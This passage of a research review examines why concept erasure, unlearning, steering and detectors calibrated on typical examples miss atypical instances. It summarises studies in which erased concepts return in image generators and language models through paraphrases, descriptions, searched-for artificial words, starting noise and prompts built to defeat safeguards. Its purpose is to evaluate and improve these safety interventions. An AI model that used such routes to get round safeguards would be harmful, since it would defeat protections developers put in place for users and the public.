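# Atypical instances of a harmful concept that survive interventions calibrated on typical ones

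## What makes an instance atypical, and what does it mean to calibrate on typical ones?

Developers often want to remove a concept from an AI model, or at least suppress it, whether the concept is nudity, a living painter's style, instructions for a weapon, or deception. They can edit the model's weights, alter its internal state while it runs, train it to refuse, or put a filter around it. All of these methods start from examples of the concept. People mostly supply obvious examples, so the intervention may leave unusual ones unaffected.

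Vehicles are a harmless example. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, applied six published methods for removing "vehicle" from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. All six edited models still drew bicycles, and when the prompts named particular kinds of vehicle, an automatic check found a vehicle in 92 to 95% of the pictures, compared with 96% before the edit. The example is crude because the models also still drew cars, which are among the most typical vehicles. The methods worked from the word "vehicle", and apparently even cars were too distant from that word to be removed.

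An intervention's *calibration set* is the set of examples that developers use to fit it and to set its strength or threshold. (The term is unrelated to calibrated probabilities.) A *typical instance* is close to the centre of a concept and is the kind that people or datasets supply first. An *atypical instance* belongs to the concept just as much but is far from the centre.

### Robins and penguins

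Psychologists showed in the 1970s that people consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. People rate a robin as a much better example of a bird than a penguin, though they have no doubt that both are birds. This conflicts with the classical view of concepts, which holds that a definition determines what belongs to a category and that all members belong equally. Eleanor Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), reported that people agree overwhelmingly in such judgments, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. The better examples share more attributes with the rest of the category and fewer with neighbouring categories. People also confirm their membership faster, and children learn it earlier.

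Prototype theory explains these findings by supposing that people carry a summary of the category, roughly an average of its members, and judge new things by their similarity to it. In exemplar theory, its main rival, people store the individual birds they have met and compare a new one with those. A penguin is a poor match for the average bird but a good match for a memory that includes even a few penguins. Experiments have supported both theories, and Rosch herself warned that typicality ratings do not show how the mind represents a category. The contrast is useful for AI models whichever theory is true of people. Some interventions work with an average of their examples and others keep more of the detail, and adding a few atypical examples to the calibration set should help more with interventions that keep the detail.

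Rosch also reported that when people list the members of a category, they name the typical ones first and most often. In experiments with artificial categories, this held even when participants had encountered all the members equally often, so familiarity alone cannot explain it. A developer who writes fifty violent prompts from memory for a calibration set is doing much the same task.

The set is probably even narrower if a language model writes the examples instead. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), people and three language models gave word associations to 490 cues. People averaged 38.4 on the measure of variability, compared with 14.5 for Mistral, 6.8 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen, and the models with less varied answers generally gave more typical ones. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 2 increased the score to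 33.8 for Mistral and 27.5 for Llama, but only to 2.6 for Qwen. This evidence is indirect, because free association is a different task from listing kinds of violence.

Birds and vehicles are simpler than the concepts that developers worry about. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) points out that the best example of a word like "violent" or "bully" is at the extreme of a scale, far from the average. The more aggressive and hateful someone is, the better an example of a bully he is. The scale also depends on context, so a violent hamster may be less violent than a friendly pit bull. If Hampton is right, the examples of violence that come to mind will tend to involve blood and weapons, and quiet forms, such as withholding medicine from a sick relative, will be atypical. The typical deception is a plain lie, in which the speaker makes a statement he knows is false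 and means to mislead. A true statement chosen to mislead is still deception, but it shares only the intention with a plain lie, and few people would offer it as their first example.

People can see some members of a concept as more typical than others even when the concept has an exact definition. In the experiments in *What some concepts might not be*, people gave graded ratings to the members of "odd number" and "female", just as they did to sports and fruit. So even a policy that lists its forbidden chemicals one by one presumably includes typical and atypical ones.

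### Four ways to be far from the centre

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from drawing vehicles. A user's request can differ from those in the calibration set in several ways. It can name an unusual vehicle, such as a sledge, or describe an ordinary car in unusual words, such as "a metal box on four wheels that people steer to work". It can be written in verse or in Faroese. It can also be submitted as a photograph of a note or as a recording, when the calibration set contained only typed text.

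Strictly speaking, Rosch's theory covers only the unusual member. Wording, form and channel change how far a request lies from the developer's examples without changing what is requested. This matters in practice because a user who gets a car by asking in Faroese still has what he wanted, while one who switches to a sledge has to accept a substitute. The four kinds of atypicality can also be combined, as in a request for a sledge written in Faroese verse.

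### Rare cases and borderline cases

Atypical instances are often rare, but the two properties are separate. Turkeys are common in America, yet a turkey is a poor example of a bird. Rosch illustrated this with a sentence about twenty or so birds perching on the telephone wires outside a window, which still works if "birds" is replaced with "sparrows" but becomes ludicrous with "turkeys". She attributed the effect to more than frequency. An obscure species of warbler, by contrast, is rare but looks like a typical bird. A filter that has learned from sparrows will probably handle the warbler. It will have trouble with turkeys, and collecting more examples in the same way will mostly add more sparrows.

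Typicality also varies with context and over time. Rosch observed that people name different animals when asked for the most typical African animal and the most typical American pet. Within hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, people rated the airplane as a more typical vehicle than before, and its rating was back to normal about four and a half months later. The instances in a calibration set can likewise stop being typical.

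Borderline cases call for a sharper distinction, because they are easy to mistake for atypical ones. Hampton offers a simple model of how the two relate. Both judgments depend on one quantity, the similarity *s* between a thing and the concept:

- typicality is T = t(*s*), which keeps rising as *s* rises;
- degree of membership is M = m(*s*), which stays near 0 for low *s*, climbs through a borderline region and levels off at 1.

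The robin and the penguin are both clearly birds, so both sit on the upper plateau of m and differ only in t. Hampton found that the model was a good fit for judgments of 482 items in 17 categories, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg had collected in 1978.

An olive is a borderline case of a fruit. People disagree about whether such items belong to a category, and they also change their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked the same participants again some weeks later. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* reports that they changed their minds up to 25% of the time, while *The Elements of Cognition*, a textbook chapter, gives a figure of up to 22%. A few of the disputed items were obscure, but ignorance was not the main cause, since participants also disagreed about whether a woman is an animal.

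Harmful concepts have many borderline cases, such as a thriller in which the hero hot-wires a car or a chemistry student's question about an explosive. If one of these gets past a filter, the developer may simply have defined the concept more narrowly. Other requests are atypical but still clearly harmful, and they get past the filter even though nearly everyone who read them would call them harmful. An evaluation that counts both kinds together produces a failure rate that is hard to interpret.

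### What developers fit each intervention to

*Concept erasure* changes a model's weights or its generation process so that the model no longer produces a given concept. Saha and colleagues describe several methods for image generators. Some retrain the layers that connect the prompt's words to the picture, so that the concept's name produces either nothing specific or a substitute. Others calculate new weights directly. The calibration set is usually the concept's name, perhaps with some short prompts that contain it.

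The tests can be just as narrow. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) tests whether an object has been erased on 200 images generated from the words "a photo of" and the object's name, though it also reports a separate score for other ways of referring to the object.

*Unlearning* changes a language model so that it no longer shows specified knowledge, such as the text of a novel or facts that would help grow a pathogen. Developers train the model against a "forget set" of documents or question-answer pairs, usually along with other material that it should retain.

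*Steering* leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model runs. Developers add a direction, called a *steering vector*, to the activations or remove it from them. A common choice is the *difference in means*, **v**, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Of all these methods, this one comes closest to using a literal prototype. To suppress the concept, developers replace an activation **h** with **h** − α**v**, choosing the strength α by trial, usually on more examples of the same sort.

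*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers give it harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless ones paired with helpful answers, or reward it for treating the two differently. People or other models write the requests, mostly in plain prose and usually in English.

*Detectors* leave the model unchanged. Some are separate classifiers that take the prompt or the answer as input. Others, called *probes*, are small classifiers that read a property from the model's internal activations. Developers fit both kinds to labelled examples with and without the concept, then set a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

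Developers usually use the calibration set twice, first to fit the method and then to decide how strongly to intervene or where to put the threshold. Typical examples can mislead them both times. For example, if a set contains 95 typical harmful requests and five atypical ones, a detector that catches all the typical requests but only one atypical request scores 96%. Developers who see only that score have no reason to move the threshold, even though the detector misses four of the five atypical requests.

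### Typical for people and typical for the model

People's sense of what is typical shapes the calibration set, but how far an intervention reaches beyond that set depends on how the model represents the concept. If models arranged birds the way people do, with robins in the middle and penguins at the edge, a tester could use intuition to find the instances the intervention misses.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' representations reflect human ratings of typicality. They digitised three classic sets of ratings, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took the *embeddings* of these words, the lists of numbers by which a model represents them, from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each item, they computed the cosine similarity between its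 embedding and that of the category name, such as "robin" or "penguin" with "bird". (The captions of the results refer to the centre of the category's cluster instead of its name, but either one measures closeness to a centre.) They then compared these similarities with the human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

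The models did fairly well at the coarse task. When the researchers grouped the embeddings into clusters, the clusters matched the human categories far better than chance. The order within a category was another matter. These are some of the correlations for the embeddings at the input layer:

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (text encoder) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
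| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The bottom three are the kind of model that people chat with, and most models of that kind stayed below 0.15. Size does not seem to help much, since Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013, has a higher correlation than all of them. Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder from the same family as CLIP, so human intuition may be a somewhat better guide to image generators. But CLIP's result here comes from its input layer. At the layer that sorted the items into categories best, CLIP's correlations fell to between 0.06 and 0.15 and BERT's to between −0.12 and 0.15. Steering vectors and probes usually work on layers inside the model, where the match with human typicality is weaker.

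Cosine similarity between single words is a crude measure, so a low correlation could mean that the model has the information in a form the measure misses. When researchers asked ChatGPT directly for typicality ratings, its ratings came close to human ones (0.60 to 0.64), according to earlier work cited in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025). Shani and colleagues also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they could not access their embeddings. Still, an intervention acts on a model's representations, not its answers, and the representations seem to agree only modestly with human judgments at best.

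Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 native Italian speakers and eight open models to list examples of 187 everyday categories, such as dog, pasta and chair, and ranked the answers by how readily people, or each model, came up with them. The best model, Nemo-12B, shared only about a quarter of its top five with the human top five. The overlap was higher for "dog". People's top five were labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever, and Nemo-12B listed beagle and Siberian husky instead of dachshund and chihuahua. Five of the eight models had bulldog in their top five, although the word is less frequent in Italian text than "chihuahua".

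Another test measured how often a model gives a sentence such as "X is a type of dog" a higher probability when X is the example people name most readily than when it is the one they name least readily. Guessing would score 50%. The best model here, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 73% on categories for which people had few examples and 61% on those with many. In the large categories, five of the eight models did worse than guessing. All the models did better when one example clearly dominated people's answers, so they do reflect human typicality to some degree. Some of the mismatch may come from language, since the participants were Italian and the models learned from multilingual or mainly English text.

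A request that is atypical for people is not necessarily atypical for the model. A tester may find a request bizarre even though it lies close to the calibration set in the model's activations. The intervention will cover that request, and the tester will be more reassured than they should be. The opposite case is worse. If a request looks ordinary to people but lies far from the calibration set in the model's activations, nobody would think to add it to the calibration set or test it. Asking people for strange examples will not find such a request, so a tester also has to measure distances inside the model.

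## Which instances survive when a concept is erased from an image generator?

Image generators are a convenient place to start because anyone can see whether a picture contains a dog. Researchers have also tested largely the same erasure methods on largely the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which makes their results easier to compare. The model dates from 2022, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer generators.

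### How developers fit an erasure

Stable Diffusion begins with random noise and removes some of it at each of 30 to 50 steps. A text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings, one for each word or fragment of a word. At every step, a network takes the unfinished picture *z* and the prompt *c* and predicts the noise in the picture, ε(*z*, *c*). It also makes a prediction with no prompt, ε(*z*). The difference between the two is the prompt's contribution, and the model multiplies it so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This technique is *classifier-free guidance*. Developers can add a negative term for something they do not want, *n*:

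ε̃ = ε(*z*) + *g* · [ε(*z*, *c*) − ε(*z*)] − *w* · [ε(*z*, *n*) − ε(*z*)]

Here *g* sets how strongly the model follows the prompt (7.5 is a common value), and *w* sets how strongly it avoids *n*. If *n* is "violence", the last term pushes each step away from whatever the word "violence" would have added to the picture, so it removes a gunfight only to the extent that the word would have added one.

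Guidance leaves the weights alone, so anyone who has a copy of the model can switch it off. Many methods change the weights instead, in roughly these steps:

1. Developers choose a target, such as the name "Van Gogh".
2. They choose a replacement. It can be an empty prompt, a wider category ("robot" for R2-D2) or something harmless ("tool" for "weapon").
3. They change the weights until the target's name leads to the replacement.
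4. They usually add a second objective that holds other concepts in place.

Four of these methods come up repeatedly in the tests. UCE calculates new weights directly for the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the picture. ESD trains the network until the concept's name produces what negative guidance would have produced. Its ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, and its ESD-u version changes the other layers. MACE retrains the cross-attention layers with small add-on modules and can erase a hundred concepts at once. Receler also searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them.

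The edit is usually calibrated on little more than the concept's name, so it affects the results of other ways of asking for the concept only if they depend on the weights it changed.

### Members of a category

Saha and colleagues ran their vehicle test on ten other broad categories too. They took 79 everyday objects and combined each with sizes, colours and materials, which gave 5,056 prompts such as "a small red wooden car". After erasing the name of a category, they asked for its members and generated four pictures per prompt. CLIP, a pair of encoders that places pictures and text in one shared space, then checked whether each picture still belonged to the category. These are the results for seven of the categories:

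| Erased category | Unedited model | Six edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Sports | 88% | 81–85% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

In seven of the 11 categories, all six edited models stayed above 80%. (The paper's text gives the number as six in one place and eight in another, but its detailed results support seven.) Erasing a category's name had almost no effect on the members of the animal and furniture categories, but it removed about a third of kitchen items.

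The instances that survive erasure include pizza, which is a very typical food. Sorting the prompts by human typicality ratings, such as Rosch's, would be a fairly easy way to test whether atypical instances survive more often.

The erasures worked better when the target was a single kind of object. The edited models still drew an erased object in 23 to 35% of pictures when the prompt named it, with or without a size, colour or material, compared with about 92% before the edit. The rate rose as the prompt moved further from the target. In one example, every method suppressed "a bird", but the edited models all still drew a red bird.

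Developers could respond by erasing every variant. Saha and colleagues tried this with "couch" and its 63 combinations of size, colour and material. Erasing them one after another worked much better than erasing them all at once, though two of the methods still produced something like a couch. The researchers could list every variant because they had defined the variants themselves, but nobody has such a list for violence.

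### Descriptions that leave out the name

A user can also ask for a thing without naming it. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* gives the example of models that no longer respond to "Van Gogh" but still produce images in his style when the prompt is "Starry Night", or even "Vincent Gogh". Only the wording of the prompt is atypical here, not the resulting picture, since *The Starry Night* is perhaps the first painting people think of when they hear his name.

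Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested this on 206 concepts and five erasure methods. They had ChatGPT write short and long descriptions that avoid the concept's name, so that a dog became a loyal companion with a wagging tail. People checked that the descriptions made sense, and automatic classifiers looked for the concept in the pictures. The table gives the share of pictures in which they found it, for the three methods that erased best:

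| Concept and prompt | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, by name | 94.3% | 10.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Objects, long description | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 29.5% |
| Art styles, by name | 67.8% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Art styles, long description | 10.9% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Celebrities, by name | 89.7% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Celebrities, long description | 7.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
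| Unsafe content, by name | 52.9% | 19.5% | 37.6% | 18.6% |
| Unsafe content, long description | 39.4% | 29.3% | 33.3% | 34.5% |

MACE almost always blocks an erased object when the prompt names it, but a long description brings the object back in almost 30% of images. Descriptions rarely bring back erased celebrities, but this isn't evidence that the erasure works, because the unedited model could seldom draw the right person from a description either. Image generators have some natural protection against unusual prompts, because a text encoder that fails to connect a prompt with the erased concept may also fail to guide the model towards drawing it.

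The results for unsafe content are the most worrying. MACE removed about 65% of the unsafe pictures when the prompt named the category, such as "self-harm" or "hate", but only about 12% when the prompt was a long description. Category names are convenient for developers to erase, but few people who want a violent image type "a violence photo"; the normal request is surely a description of a scene.

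Art styles look successfully erased in this table, with only 4.5 to 6.9% of pictures showing the style when the prompt is a long description. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing 11 methods on 18 concepts. The difference probably comes from how the two studies chose their prompts. Fuchi and Takagi had GPT-4o write prompts that imply a concept without naming it, and generally kept only those that made the unedited model draw it. Wei and colleagues kept all their descriptions, most of which failed to produce the style even before erasure.

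Fuchi and Takagi's score runs from 0 to 1. It measures how closely the edited model's picture resembles the unedited model's, and it drops to zero if automatic checks still find the concept. For art styles, ten of the 11 methods averaged between 0.18 and 0.42 on indirect prompts. The eleventh reached 0.58 but also ruined unrelated pictures. On prompts that named the style, all 11 methods got between 0.93 and 0.98 on a similar score based on captions. Scores on indirect prompts were higher for celebrities and for copyrighted characters and logos, mostly between 0.45 and 0.75. A picture can also lose points by changing in some irrelevant way, so these scores are not survival rates, but they suggest that a description that produces a style before the erasure often still produces it afterward.

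Simple paraphrases are a different matter, because the best methods now handle most of them. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, erased each of ten object classes and tested the result on paraphrases from ChatGPT, such as one about a sleek jetliner for "airplane". The share of pictures that still contained the object was as follows:

| Method | By name | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
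| Unedited model | 99.1% | 87.2% |
| ESD-x | 22.2% | 63.2% |
| ESD-u | 12.5% | 39.4% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Before the model generates an image, the method measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the direction of the unwanted concept, and converts this into a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. If the score is at least 0.5, the method subtracts the concept's direction from the whole embedding, in proportion to the score. Otherwise, it leaves the prompt unchanged. The conversion is steep, so an increase of 0.04 in the similarity can raise the score from 0.27 to 0.73.

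For objects and nudity, a detector runs a second check on the finished picture. If it finds the concept, the program subtracts the concept from the prompt and draws the picture again. This should help more with oddly worded prompts than with unusual airplanes, because an ordinary airplane is recognizable however the user asked for it.

A 2.0% survival rate is strong evidence that an erasure can work even when the prompt uses unusual wording. But the paraphrases were fairly mild. "Jetliner" is nearly a synonym of "airplane", whereas Wei and colleagues used long descriptions that avoid the name. Under MACE, which both studies tested, the survival rate was 13.8% with the paraphrases and 29.5% with the long descriptions, though this comparison is rough because the studies used different objects and detectors. Wei and colleagues did not test Xiong and colleagues' method.

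### Bloodshed, gunfights and riots

All of these objects are narrower concepts than violence. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that a broad concept has several separate modes, and that a method with a single target removes only the most obvious one. In their example of violence, two recent methods, Safree and TRCE, removed the blood from pictures but left gunfights and riots.

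Their solution is to give the model many targets. They call these prototypes, and the term means nearly the same as in psychology, except that each concept has several:

1. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept, along with a version of each that keeps everything else. For example, "a crowd throwing bottles in a rainy square" might become "a crowd waiting in a rainy square".
2. The model draws four pictures from each prompt, using the same random seeds for both versions, and CLIP turns every picture into an embedding.
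3. They subtract each embedding without the concept from each embedding with it, which gives 16 differences per pair of prompts. The rain and the square mostly cancel out, and what the concept added remains.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the 6,400 differences into 16 groups. The centre of each group is a prototype.
5. The generator takes text, so they convert each prototype into a string of artificial word embeddings. They adjust the string until CLIP places it as close to the prototype as possible.
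6. When a user submits a prompt, the program finds the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to it. If the similarity reaches a threshold τ, this prototype becomes *n* in the guidance formula. If no prototype reaches τ, the negative term disappears and the model draws the picture as usual.

In terms of the psychological theories, this is a compromise between storing one average and storing every example. As Cai and colleagues increased the number of prototypes for sexual content from one to two, four, eight and 16, a nudity detector found less and less nudity, but the pictures also matched their prompts somewhat less well.

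They tested the full method on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from users that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector, Q16, flagged the following shares:

| Category | Unedited | Prototypes | TRCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 40.1% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Sexual | 54.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
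| Hate | 21.2% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

The reduction from 35.6% to 5.2% is large, but the lead over TRCE, the best rival in the comparison, is only half a percentage point, and only 0.4 points on violence. The gap would probably be wider if TRCE regularly left gunfights and riots in place. However, I2P may contain few such prompts, Q16 may not flag such pictures reliably because it also learned from examples, or the failures in the example pictures may be uncommon. The claim about separate modes is plausible, and the test with different numbers of prototypes supports it, but these totals provide little evidence either way. Counting bloodshed, gunfights and riots separately would settle the question.

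Cai and colleagues also looked up the words closest to each prototype, which shows what the method covers. Of the 12 violence prototypes they describe, one is about blood and gore, and others are about riots, sieges, robbers, martial arts, contact sports and bars. None is about poisoning or neglect. Of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity, five are about graffiti and none is about fraud. The researchers attribute the graffiti to Stable Diffusion's training data, where captions often associate it with vandalism. People would probably not put graffiti so high on a list of crimes, so what is typical for the model differs here from what is typical for people. Clustering can preserve the variety in 400 prompts, but it cannot add a kind of violence that is missing from them.

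With a threshold, the most atypical prompts get no protection, because the model steers only when a prompt is similar enough to a prototype. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.25, a number invented for this example. A prompt about a bloody brawl has a similarity of 0.4 to the gore prototype, so the model steers away from gore at full strength. A prompt about a man quietly switching off his brother's ventilator has a similarity of only 0.2 to its nearest prototype, so the model doesn't steer. An ordinary negative prompt such as "violence" would have moved that image at least slightly away from violence.

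Lowering τ would be of limited help, because the program would then pick the nearest prototype, perhaps the one about sieges, and steer a hospital scene away from sieges. It would also begin to interfere with harmless prompts, which the threshold is meant to prevent. Long prompts could be another problem, because the program compares prototypes with a single embedding of the whole prompt, while the generator uses the embeddings of all the words. One violent detail in a long description might affect the picture while barely changing that single embedding.

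Cai and colleagues report neither a value for τ nor results by distance from the nearest prototype, so the size of this gap is unknown. Their closest experiment to a test used three sets of deliberately strange prompts that other researchers had built by computer to defeat safeguards. The prototype method let through 6.7%, 14.5% and 13.3% of the prompts in these sets, while TRCE let through 6.7%, 2.0% and 7.7%. The prototype method therefore did worse than TRCE on two of the three sets, although it had done slightly better on users' prompts. This would be expected if strange prompts fell below the threshold, but there could be other reasons. Cai and colleagues did not design their method to resist attacks.

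Variety within a concept may affect whether it survives erasure, even for simple objects. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten object classes with three methods, then asked for each object by name. Automobiles survived most often, in 44 to 59% of pictures, compared with averages of 15 to 27%. The researchers suggest that automobiles are hard to erase because they come in so many forms. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, though, because birds also come in many forms and survived in only 3 to 10% of pictures.

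### Photographs in place of words

Weng and colleagues designed their study mainly to test requests that do not rely on words. Personalisation tools can learn an artificial word from photographs of, for example, a user's dog, so that the user can put the dog into new pictures. Editing tools can work backwards from a photograph to the noise from which the model would have produced it, then generate an image again from that noise. People use both for ordinary purposes, but developers of erasure methods rarely calibrate on either.

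The table shows how often the erased object reappeared. The artificial word or the starting noise came from either the unedited model or the edited one. Getting it from the edited model requires access to that model's weights.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Artificial word, from unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Artificial word, from edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
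| Starting noise and empty prompt, from unedited model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise and empty prompt, from edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's extra training seems to help against artificial words from the unedited model, where its rate is even lower than with the object's name. It helps little against starting noise, probably because all three methods mainly change how the model responds to words, and an empty prompt contains none.

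The results for starting noise look worse than they are, because a user who supplies a photograph of an airplane and gets back an airplane has gained very little. Editing is a more serious concern when the photograph shows a real person or a protected character, because the altered picture may itself be the harm. Weng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, using a program that finds the part of the unfinished picture corresponding to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. With starting noise from the edited model, this lowered ESD's rate from 92.9% to 35.1% and UCE's from 94.9% to 54.4%.

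### Gone, or only hard to reach?

If a photograph can bring an airplane back, the model must still have been able to draw airplanes. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two things that an erasure might do. *Guidance-based avoidance* stops the word "airplane" from producing an airplane, though the model can still draw one. *Destruction-based removal* makes pictures of airplanes so improbable that the model does not produce them whatever the input. Prompting the model with the word "airplane" cannot show which has happened, because the prompt fails in both cases.

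Atypical instances may survive if developers have only stopped the concept's name from producing it, because any other input might still work, including all the subclasses, descriptions and photographs above. Once the concept itself has been removed, the wording of the request should no longer matter.

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. When they asked for a concept by name, all seven looked successful. Then they tried harder. They searched for an artificial word that would bring the concept back. They also let the unedited model draw the first ten of 50 steps and had the edited model finish the picture. In a third test, they added extra noise at every step, so that the model would wander into pictures it normally avoids, and kept the best of several attempts. The concept appeared in these shares of pictures:

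| Method | By name | Artificial word | Finishing a picture | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

UCE and gradient ascent differ by less than four points when the prompt contains the name, but by 70 points when it contains an artificial word. A test that uses only the name therefore cannot show whether a method removed the concept or only blocked the path from the name to it. The methods at the bottom of the table act more directly on the pictures themselves. Gradient ascent trains the model to draw the concept worse. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw it better, then moves the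 original's weights in the opposite direction. These methods also damaged unrelated pictures more.

The images that replaced the erased concept are consistent with this explanation. As the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors increasingly produced one consistent substitute, as if generation were still guided towards the concept but ended at its nearest neighbour. The two versions of ESD produced a mixture of unrelated images, much as a model does without a prompt.

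This division has exceptions. The task-vector model resisted artificial words, yet when Lu and colleagues covered part of *The Starry Night*, it filled the gap with something recognisably like Van Gogh. STEREO also resisted artificial words but finished about a fifth of the half-drawn pictures. In one case, extra noise brought back an erased church after both methods of searching for a better input had failed. An erasure that passes one of these tests may still fail another, so a good result is evidence but not proof that the concept is gone.

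Even methods that actually remove a concept from a model are calibrated on examples. To make a model worse at drawing churches, developers need pictures of churches, and those will mostly have steeples. Lu and colleagues checked whether an erased object came back, but they did not test its unusual forms separately. The classifier used to detect churches may also have missed a converted barn with a cross on the door. They did not study abstract ideas such as violence. To remove violence this way, a developer would first have to collect pictures of it, and would presumably start with bloody ones.

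## Does unlearning in language models reach knowledge that is asked for in unusual ways?

Unlearning is roughly the language-model counterpart of concept erasure in image generators, and it is just as hard to tell whether it has removed the knowledge. A model that no longer answers "Who wrote *The Shining*?" may have lost the fact or may only have stopped giving it in response to that question. Researchers test this by asking for the same fact in other ways, mostly using harmless material such as celebrities, novels and invented people.

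### How developers fit unlearning

Besides the forget set, developers need a retain set of material that the model should keep. They train the model on both to reduce a combined loss, which Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write in this general form:

loss = forget loss (averaged over the forget set) + α · retain loss (averaged over the retain set)

The number α sets the weight of the retain set. The forget loss comes in several versions. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, making the correct answer less probable. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) does this more gently and is less likely to wreck the model. Another version trains the model to reply "I don't know". All of these versions act on particular strings of words.

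RMU, a method from 2024, acts on the model's activations instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to remove knowledge that could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It works as follows:

1. Developers pick a layer of the model and draw a random direction **u**, which stays fixed. They also keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. For each token *t* (a word or fragment) in the forget set, they push the activation **h**(*t*) at that layer towards a large multiple of **u**. The forget loss is the average of ‖**h**(*t*) − *c* · **u**‖², where *c* sets the size.
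3. For each token in the retain set, they hold the activation near its original value **h**₀(*t*). The retain loss is the average of ‖**h**(*t*) − **h**₀(*t*)‖².
4. They add the two losses, with weight α on the second, and adjust only the chosen layer and the two before it.

The later layers cannot process the oversized activations properly, so the model performs poorly on the subject. RMU should handle new wordings better than methods that suppress particular strings, because it is likely to have the same effect on any text that produces similar activations. But its two losses don't determine what happens to a request that resembles neither the forget set nor the retain set.

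### What a multiple-choice score can show

The WMDP benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the unlearning method RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by only one point. However, the forget set for biology consisted of the papers the questions came from, so the test stays close to the calibration set. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

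A model can score low even if no knowledge has been removed. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that an instruction in the prompt, which changes no weights, lowered WMDP accuracy about as much as SSD, one of the methods Li and colleagues had compared with RMU. The instruction was less effective than RMU on biology and cybersecurity. The same wrong answer can also hide differences between methods. In an example from *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), NPO and RMU both moved a model from the correct option B to option D, but the two models behaved quite differently when they had to write an answer.

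A score somewhat above 25% isn't necessarily a failure. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the researchers checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 to be harmless. They calculated that a model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would still score about 30%.

### The same fact in another form

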